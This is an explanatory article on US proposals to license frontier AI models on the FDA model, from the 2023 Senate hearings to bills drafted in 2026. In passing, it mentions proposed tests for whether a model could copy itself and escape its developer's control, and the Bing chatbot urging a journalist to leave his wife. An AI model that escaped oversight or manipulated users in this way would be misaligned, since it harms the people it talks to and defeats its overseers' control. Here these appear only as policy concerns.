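# Proposals for FDA-style licensing of frontier AI models in the United States

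## What the FDA does before and after a drug is sold

Proposals for FDA-style licensing would require developers to get permission from the United States government before they build or release frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. The idea became widely known in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, backed licensing at a Senate hearing. Its supporters have often cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the example to follow. The FDA is the federal agency that decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. It also oversees medical devices, food, cosmetics and tobacco, but many of these products can be sold without its approval. The AI proposals are mostly based on how it regulates new drugs.

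### One new drug, from first trial to pharmacy

The basic rule, in Section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, is that nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application for it is in effect. The rest of the process covers how a company gets that approval and how it can lose it.

Before a company tests a new drug in people, it must send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application with animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and trial plans. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, part of its public guide to drug development, the review team then has 30 days to assess the application. It can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the trial, for example if participants would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare. The statute lets a trial begin 30 days after submission unless the agency intervenes,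 but the company cannot later sell the drug until the agency approves it.

The trials run in phases, and each phase exposes more people than the one before.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early signs of benefit | About 33% |
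| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, rarer side effects | About 25–30% |
| 4 (after approval) | Several thousand | Varies | Safety in wider use | Does not apply |

If those shares apply one after another, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The company runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA gives it wide latitude in designing them. The company can also ask to meet with the agency to settle the design and size of its main trials in advance. Once the agreement is in writing and testing begins, the agency cannot change it without the company's consent, unless a senior reviewer identifies a substantial scientific issue that has come up since.

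The company then files a New Drug Application, which must contain everything it has learned about the drug, from the animal studies to Phase 3, along with the proposed label. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and a further $416,857 a year for most approved prescription products. Congress created these fees in 1992, and they help pay for faster reviews. Small companies can get a waiver for their first application, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee.

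The statute allows the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, or longer if the applicant agrees, but the agency works to its own goals. The FDA's *Step 4* gives a range of 6 to 10 months for a complete application. The shorter period is for "priority" drugs, which generally promise a significant improvement over existing treatments for a serious condition. For a drug with a wholly new active ingredient, the clock starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, according to *What to Expect During the NDA Review Process* by the consultancy ProPharma. The total wait for these drugs is therefore about 8 months with priority review and 12 without. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *FDA Drug Approval* (2020) that review times largely matched the goals.

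During those months, physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists each review their own part of the file. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The agency may consult a committee of outside experts on hard cases. A senior official then decides whether to approve the drug.

Under the U.S. Code's grounds for refusal, the company bears the burden of proof. The FDA refuses approval if the company's tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. To prove effectiveness, the company needs "substantial evidence", which means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA's public guide refers to two large controlled trials, though the statute also lets the agency accept one such trial with confirmatory evidence. A company that is refused approval can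 ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

The FDA approves a drug only if it concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. The label states the intended use, and the agency and the company work out the label's wording together.

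After approving a drug, the FDA continues to track its safety through post-market monitoring. The manufacturer must report serious side effects, and Phase 4 studies can pick up harms too rare to appear among 3,000 volunteers. If new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or that its safety or effectiveness is no longer established, the agency must withdraw approval after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. If there is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The Secretary cannot delegate this power to FDA officials.

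### Six features, and the case of medical devices

Six features of the FDA's work matter for the comparison with AI:

1. Nobody may sell the product until the regulator approves it.
2. The burden of proof is on the applicant.
3. Testing proceeds in stages, with more people exposed at each stage.
4. The regulator weighs benefits against risks for a stated use.
5. Scrutiny rises with risk.
6. The regulator monitors products after sale and can withdraw them.

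Policy writers use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a product cannot go on the market until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it.

The FDA scrutinises riskier products more closely, as is easiest to see in medical devices, which it sorts into three classes. Class I includes elastic bandages and tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general rules on labelling, manufacturing and registration, but 93% of Class I devices need no submission to the agency before sale, according to *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, training slides by the FDA officer Kimberly Piermatteo. Class II includes dialysis equipment and many catheters. Most of these go through "510(k) clearance", in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA notes that only a small percentage of these submissions require clinical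 data. Class III covers mechanical heart valves, implantable infusion pumps and other devices that sustain life or could do serious harm. These generally need full premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that they are safe and effective.

According to Piermatteo, 35% of devices are in Class I, 53% are in Class II and 9% are in Class III, while the rest are unclassified. The route that most resembles drug approval therefore applies to fewer than one device in ten. Small differences in design can move a product up a class. For example, a manual stethoscope is in Class I and exempt from 510(k), while an electronic one is in Class II and needs clearance.

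The law automatically puts a new type of device into Class III, the high-risk class, because there is no existing device for it to be equivalent to. A maker who thinks this is too strict can use the "De Novo" route, described in the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, and argue that lighter controls would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

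The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. An application took effect automatically if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, according to the agency's historian John Swann in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical data, and she refused to approve the drug despite pressure from the company. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected about 8,000 to 10,000 babies worldwide. After the scandal, Congress revived a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, and both houses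 passed it unanimously in October 1962. The law required manufacturers to prove effectiveness through adequate and well-controlled studies, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). It also ended the 60-day rule, so companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

The 1962 law was only partly a response to the problems thalidomide exposed. Kelsey had blocked the drug under the old law, on safety grounds. The United States still had about 17 cases among newborns. Roughly 10 came from what the company called an investigation, in which more than 1,000 doctors gave patients the unapproved drug, and in the others the parents had brought it from abroad. The 1962 law tightened supervision of trials and required patients' informed consent. But its requirement that drugs be proven effective addressed a complaint from Kefauver's earlier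 hearings on drug prices, that some medicines on sale did not work.

### Registration, licence and approval

The AI debate often runs together three things that the FDA keeps apart.

Registration requires people or companies to tell the government about themselves or their products, but not to get its permission. Most drug and device factories must register with the FDA, which warns that registration does not mean it has approved the factory or its products.

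Licensing a firm means permitting it to carry on an activity, which the FDA rarely does. It inspects drug factories, often as part of a product application, but does not approve them separately. Mammography clinics are an exception, because each must hold a certificate showing that it can provide good-quality mammograms.

The FDA approves each drug for a stated use. A company with ten approved drugs must still apply for the eleventh, however good its record.

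The terms are inconsistent even in medicine, since the law uses "licensure" for vaccines and other biological products, where the permission also belongs to the product. In proposals for AI, a licence is a government permission that a developer must hold to build or release certain models, and that the government can withdraw. That could mean one permit for a company or a separate decision on every model. Only separate decisions on each model would closely resemble what the FDA does with drugs.

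### An FDA for software, before 2023

The idea of treating software this way predates the current wave of AI. The fullest early version is *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), a law review article that Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote in a personal capacity. The article proposed a new federal agency, modelled on the FDA, that would keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until they were shown to be safe and effective for their intended use. The agency would also require satisfactory measures against harmful misuse, a condition that is not among the statutory grounds for refusing a drug.

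Tutt compared machine-learning systems to drugs, many of which help and harm people through mechanisms that nobody understands well. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually trace an error to its source, but machine-learning systems learn from data, and their makers may not know why they fail. When IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", and its engineers could only guess why. Tutt also argued that lawsuits would be too slow a remedy, because it is hard to trace an injury to an algorithm and then to a responsible person, and that separate agencies for cars, aircraft and finance would each see only some uses of a technology common to all three.

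Tutt's proposed agency would exempt most software and scrutinise only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types. Tutt sketched a scale from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, through "black box" systems at Type 2, to software of human intelligence at Type 3 and software that can improve itself at Type 4. A self-driving car might have to be shown, with 95% confidence, to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The agency could also approve an algorithm for one use only, such as cruise control on highways, and penalise anyone who used it for another purpose ("off-label"). Tutt wrote much less about monitoring after release.

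Tutt answered the objection that it was too early to regulate by saying that algorithms develop so fast that there would be little time between too early and too late. But the article relied mainly on the history of drug regulation. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous liquid without testing for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. Congress then passed the 1938 act. Tutt concluded that the country should create an agency for algorithms before an equivalent disaster. This history is good evidence that disasters lead to regulation, but weaker evidence that legislators can write sound rules in advance, since Congress gave the FDA its main powers over drugs after people had been harmed.

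Others had similar ideas. The mathematician Hannah Fry, talking to Michael Segal in *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*, compared the trade in data and algorithms to the days when anyone could bottle coloured liquid and sell it as medicine. Nicholson Price, in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017), wanted a less dominant regulator even for medical algorithms, one that would disclose enough information for hospitals, insurers and doctors to evaluate them alongside the FDA. In *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, listed Tutt's article first among calls for an "FDA for AI".

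Tutt's sample standards were for self-driving cars, stock-trading programs and software that screens job applicants. Each has one intended use, so a regulator knows what to measure. The article offered no sample standard for Types 3 and 4. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test it against, because people use it for programming, medical questions and many other things.

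## What Altman, Marcus, and Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023

Tutt's sample standards were for algorithms that each did one job. By May 2023 Congress was dealing with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI had released six months earlier. On 16 May a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of a series of hearings on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal began by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, in an imitation of his voice made by software trained on his Senate speeches. Several senators said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

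The witnesses were Altman; Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic; and Christina Montgomery of IBM, who argued against a new agency. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Altman and Marcus both supported licensing but had different systems in mind.

### Altman: a licence above a capability threshold

In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested "licensing or registration" for models above a capability threshold. In his oral testimony, he spoke of "licensing and testing" for the development and release of such models. Unlike licensing, registration alone would not require developers to get permission.

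His answers to questions were firmer. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should be able to take the licence away. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman gave the fullest version of his plan:

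- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could revoke the licence.
- A model would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment. One such test was whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
- Independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the safety thresholds.

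The plan combines a licence for the developer with tests for each model, and the tests are the part that resembles drug approval. But Altman never mentioned the FDA at the hearing. Senators raised a comparison with nuclear power instead, and when Senator Peter Welch returned to it near the end, Altman called it "a great analogy".

A nuclear licence is required before construction, while the FDA's control over a new drug begins only with human trials. Altman wanted licensing to cover development as well as release, which is closer to the nuclear model. He told Hawley that a model should have to pass safety standards before training, but did not explain how anyone could test an untrained model.

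Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, with a threshold that could change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as, off the cuff, persuade or manipulate people or help create novel biological agents. Less capable models would come under a different framework, so that the law did not hold back start-ups, researchers and open-source developers.

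Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for future systems, not for what models could do in 2023. He meant it to apply as the industry approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. That position is hard to reconcile with his first example of a threshold, a model's ability to persuade and manipulate. Earlier in the hearing, he had called this ability one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited early research in which language models changed users' opinions. A threshold based on persuasion might have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time.

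The best argument for Altman's plan is that it would affect very few companies. He said that only a small number could afford to train frontier models, so a regulator could watch them closely and leave everyone else free to work. Those few would have a strong reason to comply, because losing the licence could put them out of business. Altman also thought that the United States could extend its standards abroad, since it had power over the leading companies and the supply of advanced chips. But a narrow rule misses harm from models below the threshold, and Altman conceded that people can do great harm with a smaller model.

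Kennedy had asked Altman to send him the tests. Altman's reply of 22 June suggests that much of the testing regime did not yet exist. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, enclosed the GPT-4 "system card", a document on the risks that OpenAI had looked for in the model, and described how the company decided what to release. A safety board reviewed models likely to have significantly greater or more novel capabilities. OpenAI set numerical targets for some risks, such as a minimum rate of refusals in a particular category, and for others judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risk had settled. Altman gave no list of pass marks that an agency could adopt, and he said that researchers were still developing standard tests for dangerous capabilities.

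In his written answers, Altman also described weaker licence requirements. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, but said only that licensees "could be required" to assess risks before deployment and to adopt strong security and safeguards. A company could meet a requirement to assess risks without having to pass a test. He left open how to define the covered models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. He listed drug manufacturing, air travel, power generation and banking as industries where licences are common. This was the closest he came to citing the FDA, and the comparison is inexact because the FDA rarely licenses firms.

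Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he said at another Senate hearing that the country needed to keep doing what had worked for so long and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, when he had asked for an agency to license and audit models.

### Marcus: a safety review before mass release

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, brought up the FDA at the hearing. In answer to Kennedy, he asked for "a safety review like we use with the FDA" before widespread deployment. He said somebody should examine a product before a company releases it to 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and more funding for research on trustworthy AI.

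Marcus suggested to Hirono that, to get a licence, a developer would have to explain why the benefits outweighed the harms and make a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy. Qualified outside scientists would then judge whether the developer had done enough.

Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, a program that gave language models access to the internet and to source code. An outside developer had built it within weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, and Marcus thought an external agency should ask about cybersecurity before such products came out. But the example also shows how hard the reviewers' job would be, because if they had looked only at OpenAI's plugins, they would have had to predict what other people would build with them.

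In arguing for recall powers, Marcus cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which had urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife in February 2023. Marcus thought Microsoft should have temporarily withdrawn the chatbot, as Meta had withdrawn its Galactica model after problems. Microsoft did not, and he called this a "wakeup call".

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave a different account to the same subcommittee in September. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he said that only 20,000 people had access to the chatbot at the time, the journalist had spent two hours trying to break it, and Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. If this is right, the limited release served part of the purpose of an early clinical trial, since it revealed a fault before most people could encounter it. But Hawley, who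 was asking about 13-year-old users, said he did not want children to be Microsoft's guinea pigs. The comparison with medicine supports his argument, because people in drug trials give informed consent.

Marcus based his threshold on the number of users. He had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he told Hawley that he really wanted to pause deployment, not research, until developers had good safety cases. He would also let a company release a product to one million or 10 million people to find problems before it reached a billion.

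On 13 June, Marcus (2023) suggested in *Replies to Senate Queries* that large deployments should go through "something analogous to clinical trials for new medicines", with outside experts who could ask for more data or further safeguards. Small research deployments would face minimal requirements, such as simple registration. After release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation.

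He suggested the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point for the new agency, though he said he was no expert on how regulators should be structured. The agency would have a commissioner, with directors for different forms of AI, such as chatbots and driverless cars, or for different risks, such as cybercrime and market manipulation. He also used "licensing" in a second sense, pairing it with watermarking as a way to trace harm back to the company responsible.

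Marcus's proposal is much closer to drug regulation than Altman's. It is also more practical in one respect, because a company can count its users more easily than it can measure dangerous capabilities. It suits many of the harms that worried Marcus, such as misinformation and bad medical advice, which spread further as more people use a product. It works less well when a few users could do enormous damage, for example with a model that helps them design a pathogen. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot limit it to a million users, because anyone can download and run it.

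Marcus also did not say what researchers would compare in a trial of a chatbot, or what result would be good enough. In a controlled drug trial, they usually compare people who receive the drug with people who do not, and measure an outcome they chose in advance.

### Blumenthal and Hawley: the Bipartisan Framework

At the May hearing, both senators had doubts about the agency that Altman and Marcus wanted. Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and he suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Blumenthal warned that AI companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. He added that government regulation, including the FDA's, had produced five failures for every success.

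Blumenthal and Hawley's own plan combined an agency with a right to sue. They announced it on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. The text from Blumenthal's office is a short outline with five pillars, the first of which is licensing.

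The licensing pillar covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. This is broader than Altman's plan, which left out the models of the day. The companies would have to register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain four programmes:

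- risk management
- pre-deployment testing
- data governance
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. It would also report on technological developments and AI's economic effects, including those on employment. Its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, which respond directly to Hawley's worry about agencies and are meant partly to limit the "revolving door" between regulators and industry.

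The outline does not make clear whether the body would decide on each model. It proposes a licensing regime, but the first duty it describes is registration. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which supported the plan, interpreted it as requiring a company developing a model like GPT-4 to apply for and receive a licence. At the September hearing Blumenthal spoke of licensing companies "engaged in high-risk AI development".

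If the licence belongs to the company, a developer with the right programmes could release successive models without a separate decision on each. The outline requires testing before deployment but sets no result that a model must achieve and gives no grounds for refusing or revoking a licence. On this reading, the licence is more like the certificate that a mammography clinic must hold than the approval of a new drug.

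There is a reasonable case for licensing companies in this way, because a regulator can check whether a company tests its models and reports incidents even without agreement on what a safe general-purpose model looks like. Altman's June answers suggest that there was no such agreement. But a company with a good testing programme can still release a dangerous model, and the outline does not state that the oversight body could stop it.

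The other four pillars cover legal liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Under the liability pillar, people could sue AI companies for harm, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. The transparency pillar includes a public database of models and significant incidents, which would help with monitoring products after release.

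Smith backed the framework on 12 September, four days after its announcement. He called licensing indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios, though not enough to deal with every issue. He compared an AI licence to a driving licence, and said that a company should not be able to make a model available until it had passed "through that gate". That remark describes approval before release more clearly than the framework does, although a driving licence belongs to the driver and covers many journeys. Smith did not want one agency to do everything, and thought the FDA should continue to approve drugs and learn to assess AI itself.

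William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, preferred rules that varied by sector and risk. He said that existing laws already covered many uses of AI, and that high-risk sectors could have stricter licensing where necessary. He dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction, arguing that people would always decide how much power to give AI models. He also said that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, which conflicts with Altman's claim that control over chips gave the United States leverage. Dally knew the chip market well, but Nvidia had a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions on it.

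Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but only "half measures", because companies could turn them into box-ticking exercises. This is a serious concern for a licence that depends on company programmes. Hartzog praised the senators for bringing many tools to the problem, but he wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all. He had argued for banning facial recognition outright, while the senators proposed licensing it.

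CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that its director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. Kennedy was more cautious, telling the September hearing that senators were not nearly ready to write a well-designed bill and would probably take "baby steps". Two years later, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a bill to keep advanced models off the market until they met safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

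### What the three proposals took from the FDA

The table compares the 2023 proposals with the six features of FDA regulation. "Explicit" means the proposers stated the feature, and "implied" means their plan suggests it without stating it. None of the proposers called for a regulator to approve a general-purpose model for one stated use, as the FDA does with a drug.

| FDA feature | Altman | Marcus | Blumenthal and Hawley |
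|---|---|---|---|
| No sale before approval | Explicit in May, when he wanted models to pass tests before deployment; weaker in June | Explicit for large-scale deployment | Implied by the licence, but with no clear decision on each model |
| Burden of proof on the applicant | Implied by the tests | Explicit, through the safety case | Implied by the conditions for a licence |
| Staged testing with more people at each stage | Absent | Implied by the clinical-trial analogy and lighter rules for small deployments | Absent; testing required, but no stages |
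| Benefits weighed against risks for a stated use | Absent | Explicit on benefits and risks; absent on stated use | Absent |
| More scrutiny for higher risk | Explicit, by capability | Explicit, by scale of deployment | Explicit, by type of model and use |
| Monitoring and withdrawal after release | Explicit on revoking licences; monitoring implied | Explicit on both | Explicit on incident reporting; withdrawal implied |

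## Later designs and bills: approval before release, or power to block

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework left open whether a regulator would decide on each model. Some later proposals call for approval regulation, which requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. Others let the release go ahead unless the government blocks it, and the government usually has to show that the model is dangerous.

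The choice between approval and blocking power matters most when a model is neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. The FDA refuses a drug if it has too little information to judge the drug's safety. A government with only blocking power must allow an uncertain model's release unless it can make a case against the model.

### One frontier model under approval regulation

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed plan for approval regulation of frontier AI. It takes most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft, and only some principles from the FDA. A company developing a model, like one developing an aircraft, spends heavily on a design, builds a prototype and can test it before any customer uses it. Salvador also cited the FAA's safety record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010,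 though a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.

The plan assumes a new regulator inside the Department of Energy. A company might, for example, want to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and offer it to the public through a website.

The company first discusses the project informally with the regulator, then reports how much computing power it expects to use. This model exceeds 10^26 operations, the threshold above which every model needs certification. Smaller projects normally leave the process at this stage, but the regulator can keep one in if it falls just short of the threshold or has an unusual design.

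Next, the company applies for permission to train. Its application covers the model's design, training data, intended release, training timetable, safety measures and protection against theft. The company must also predict how the model will perform on tests at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. A board of independent experts and senior officials checks all this and can refuse permission.

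Altman had not explained how anyone could test a model before training it. Salvador proposes examining the company's precautions and its forecast of the model's abilities instead. The company has a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating means paying for extra safeguards and underestimating risks a pause in training. But Salvador acknowledges that forecasts can miss abilities that emerge suddenly, which are the ones a regulator would most want to know about.

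During training, the company tests saved versions of the model while the regulator carries out inspections. For example, if the model already matches the best in existence a third of the way through training, after 10^26 operations, and is still improving quickly, the board can order a pause.

Meanwhile, the regulator lists requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. FAA requirements can be quite specific. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds requirements for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. For an AI model, Salvador suggests a limit on harmful answers in a test for bias. A model that can browse the web by itself might also have to obey the files that list which pages automated visitors should avoid.

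When training ends, the company runs the experiments and submits a safety case, which consists of the results and arguments that link them to the requirements. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and can add its own.

If the tests leave it unclear whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the board can ask for more experiments. If the board decides that the model cannot meet the requirement as it stands, the company can modify the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or propose a more limited release, for instance to vetted laboratories. The company cannot release the model until the board is satisfied.

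Approval comes with a document that states how the company may deploy the model, much as a label states a drug's intended use. Any other deployment is illegal. After release, the company must report harmful incidents, tell the regulator when it plans to adjust the model to fix a safety problem, and help retest the model as new tools make it more capable. The certificate does not need regular renewal, but the regulator can suspend or revoke it, or fine the company.

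Unlike drug approval, the plan has no equivalent of clinical trial phases, and the regulator checks whether the model meets safety and security requirements, not whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Salvador explains what good requirements would look like but does not list specific ones. The FAA has had decades to refine its rules, while an AI regulator would start with almost none. Salvador suggests that the first requirements might have to rely more on broad principles than on exact test scores, which would leave the board a lot of discretion.

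### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Salvador's plan. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Developers that did not comply could not release their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

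The bill's text contains no safety criteria for models to meet, contrary to Nextgov's description. Developers must take part in the tests, but their models do not have to pass. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill does not authorize it to block a release because of them. The imaginary model with the unclear biology results could therefore be released, as could a model with much worse results.

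*Review* (2025), a post on a blog about chemical security, argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would amount to de facto regulation. This is partly right, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and the department could therefore delay a release by asking for more material. But a developer that answered every request would be free to release its model.

In effect, the bill would set up a study with compulsory participants. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight that includes licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators had proposed licences in 2023 and now proposed research into what licences should require. There is a good case for this order, because the research could supply the requirements that Salvador's plan lacks.

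The study would also have problems. The bill provides no new funding, as *Review* noted, and it defines some risks very loosely. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system acts against its instructions, which chatbots often do. The threshold could also become outdated, because the department could not change it without a joint resolution of Congress. Salvador noted that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters was outperforming the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

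### Three bills from late 2026

By December 2026 Congress had three broader proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what a developer would have to do before releasing a model.

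Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, because a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would verify the models. The bill resembles Altman's 2023 plan for a licensing agency with outside auditors. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them at every company. Under such an approval rule, the developer of the imaginary model would normally have to resolve the doubts about biology before release.

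Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act started with much lighter duties. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the July version, developers would publish safety frameworks, file reports before deployment and report serious incidents, according to an endorsement published by Capitol Releases. These duties are closer to registration than to licensing, since a developer could release a model once it had filed its report, without waiting for a response. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the bill "a visibility bill at heart", though the bill also included independent audits and an emergency power.

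Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It gives the government power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues called it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. One supporter of the July version argued that rules written into law would soon be out of date, and that a competitive market of independent verifiers would work better. If developers can choose their verifiers, however, competition may favour lenient ones. Under this bill, the imaginary model could go on sale unless the government judged it dangerous enough to block.

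The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines the two approaches. Models would have to meet government standards, and federal evaluators inside the companies would test them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, Maloy put the burden on developers, saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Jacobs described civil penalties for violations and an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power resembles the Health Secretary's authority to suspend a drug that is an imminent hazard.

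In other respects the SAFE AI Act goes beyond anything the FDA does. The evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill restricts only access from outside the developer. Internal use could matter a great deal if a company relies on its model to write code or do research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The FDA does not limit how quickly companies can discover better drugs.

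Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, even though only the MONITOR Act creates a full licensing system. This is reasonable, because an approval requirement is only as strict as the tests a model must pass. They thought the SAFE AI Act's main weakness was timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

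### How much the government must prove

Some blocking powers would also be harder to use than others. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating. The draft would give the government a much narrower power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by first showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This nearly reverses the rules for drugs, where the company has the burden of proof and an emergency suspension comes before the hearing.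 Unclear biology results would probably not be enough to block a model under Anthropic's draft.

Involving a court could prevent an official acting alone from blocking a model for political reasons or on weak evidence, when a delay could cost the developer a great deal. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. A judge would also face the same scientific uncertainty as a regulator, probably with less expertise and less time.

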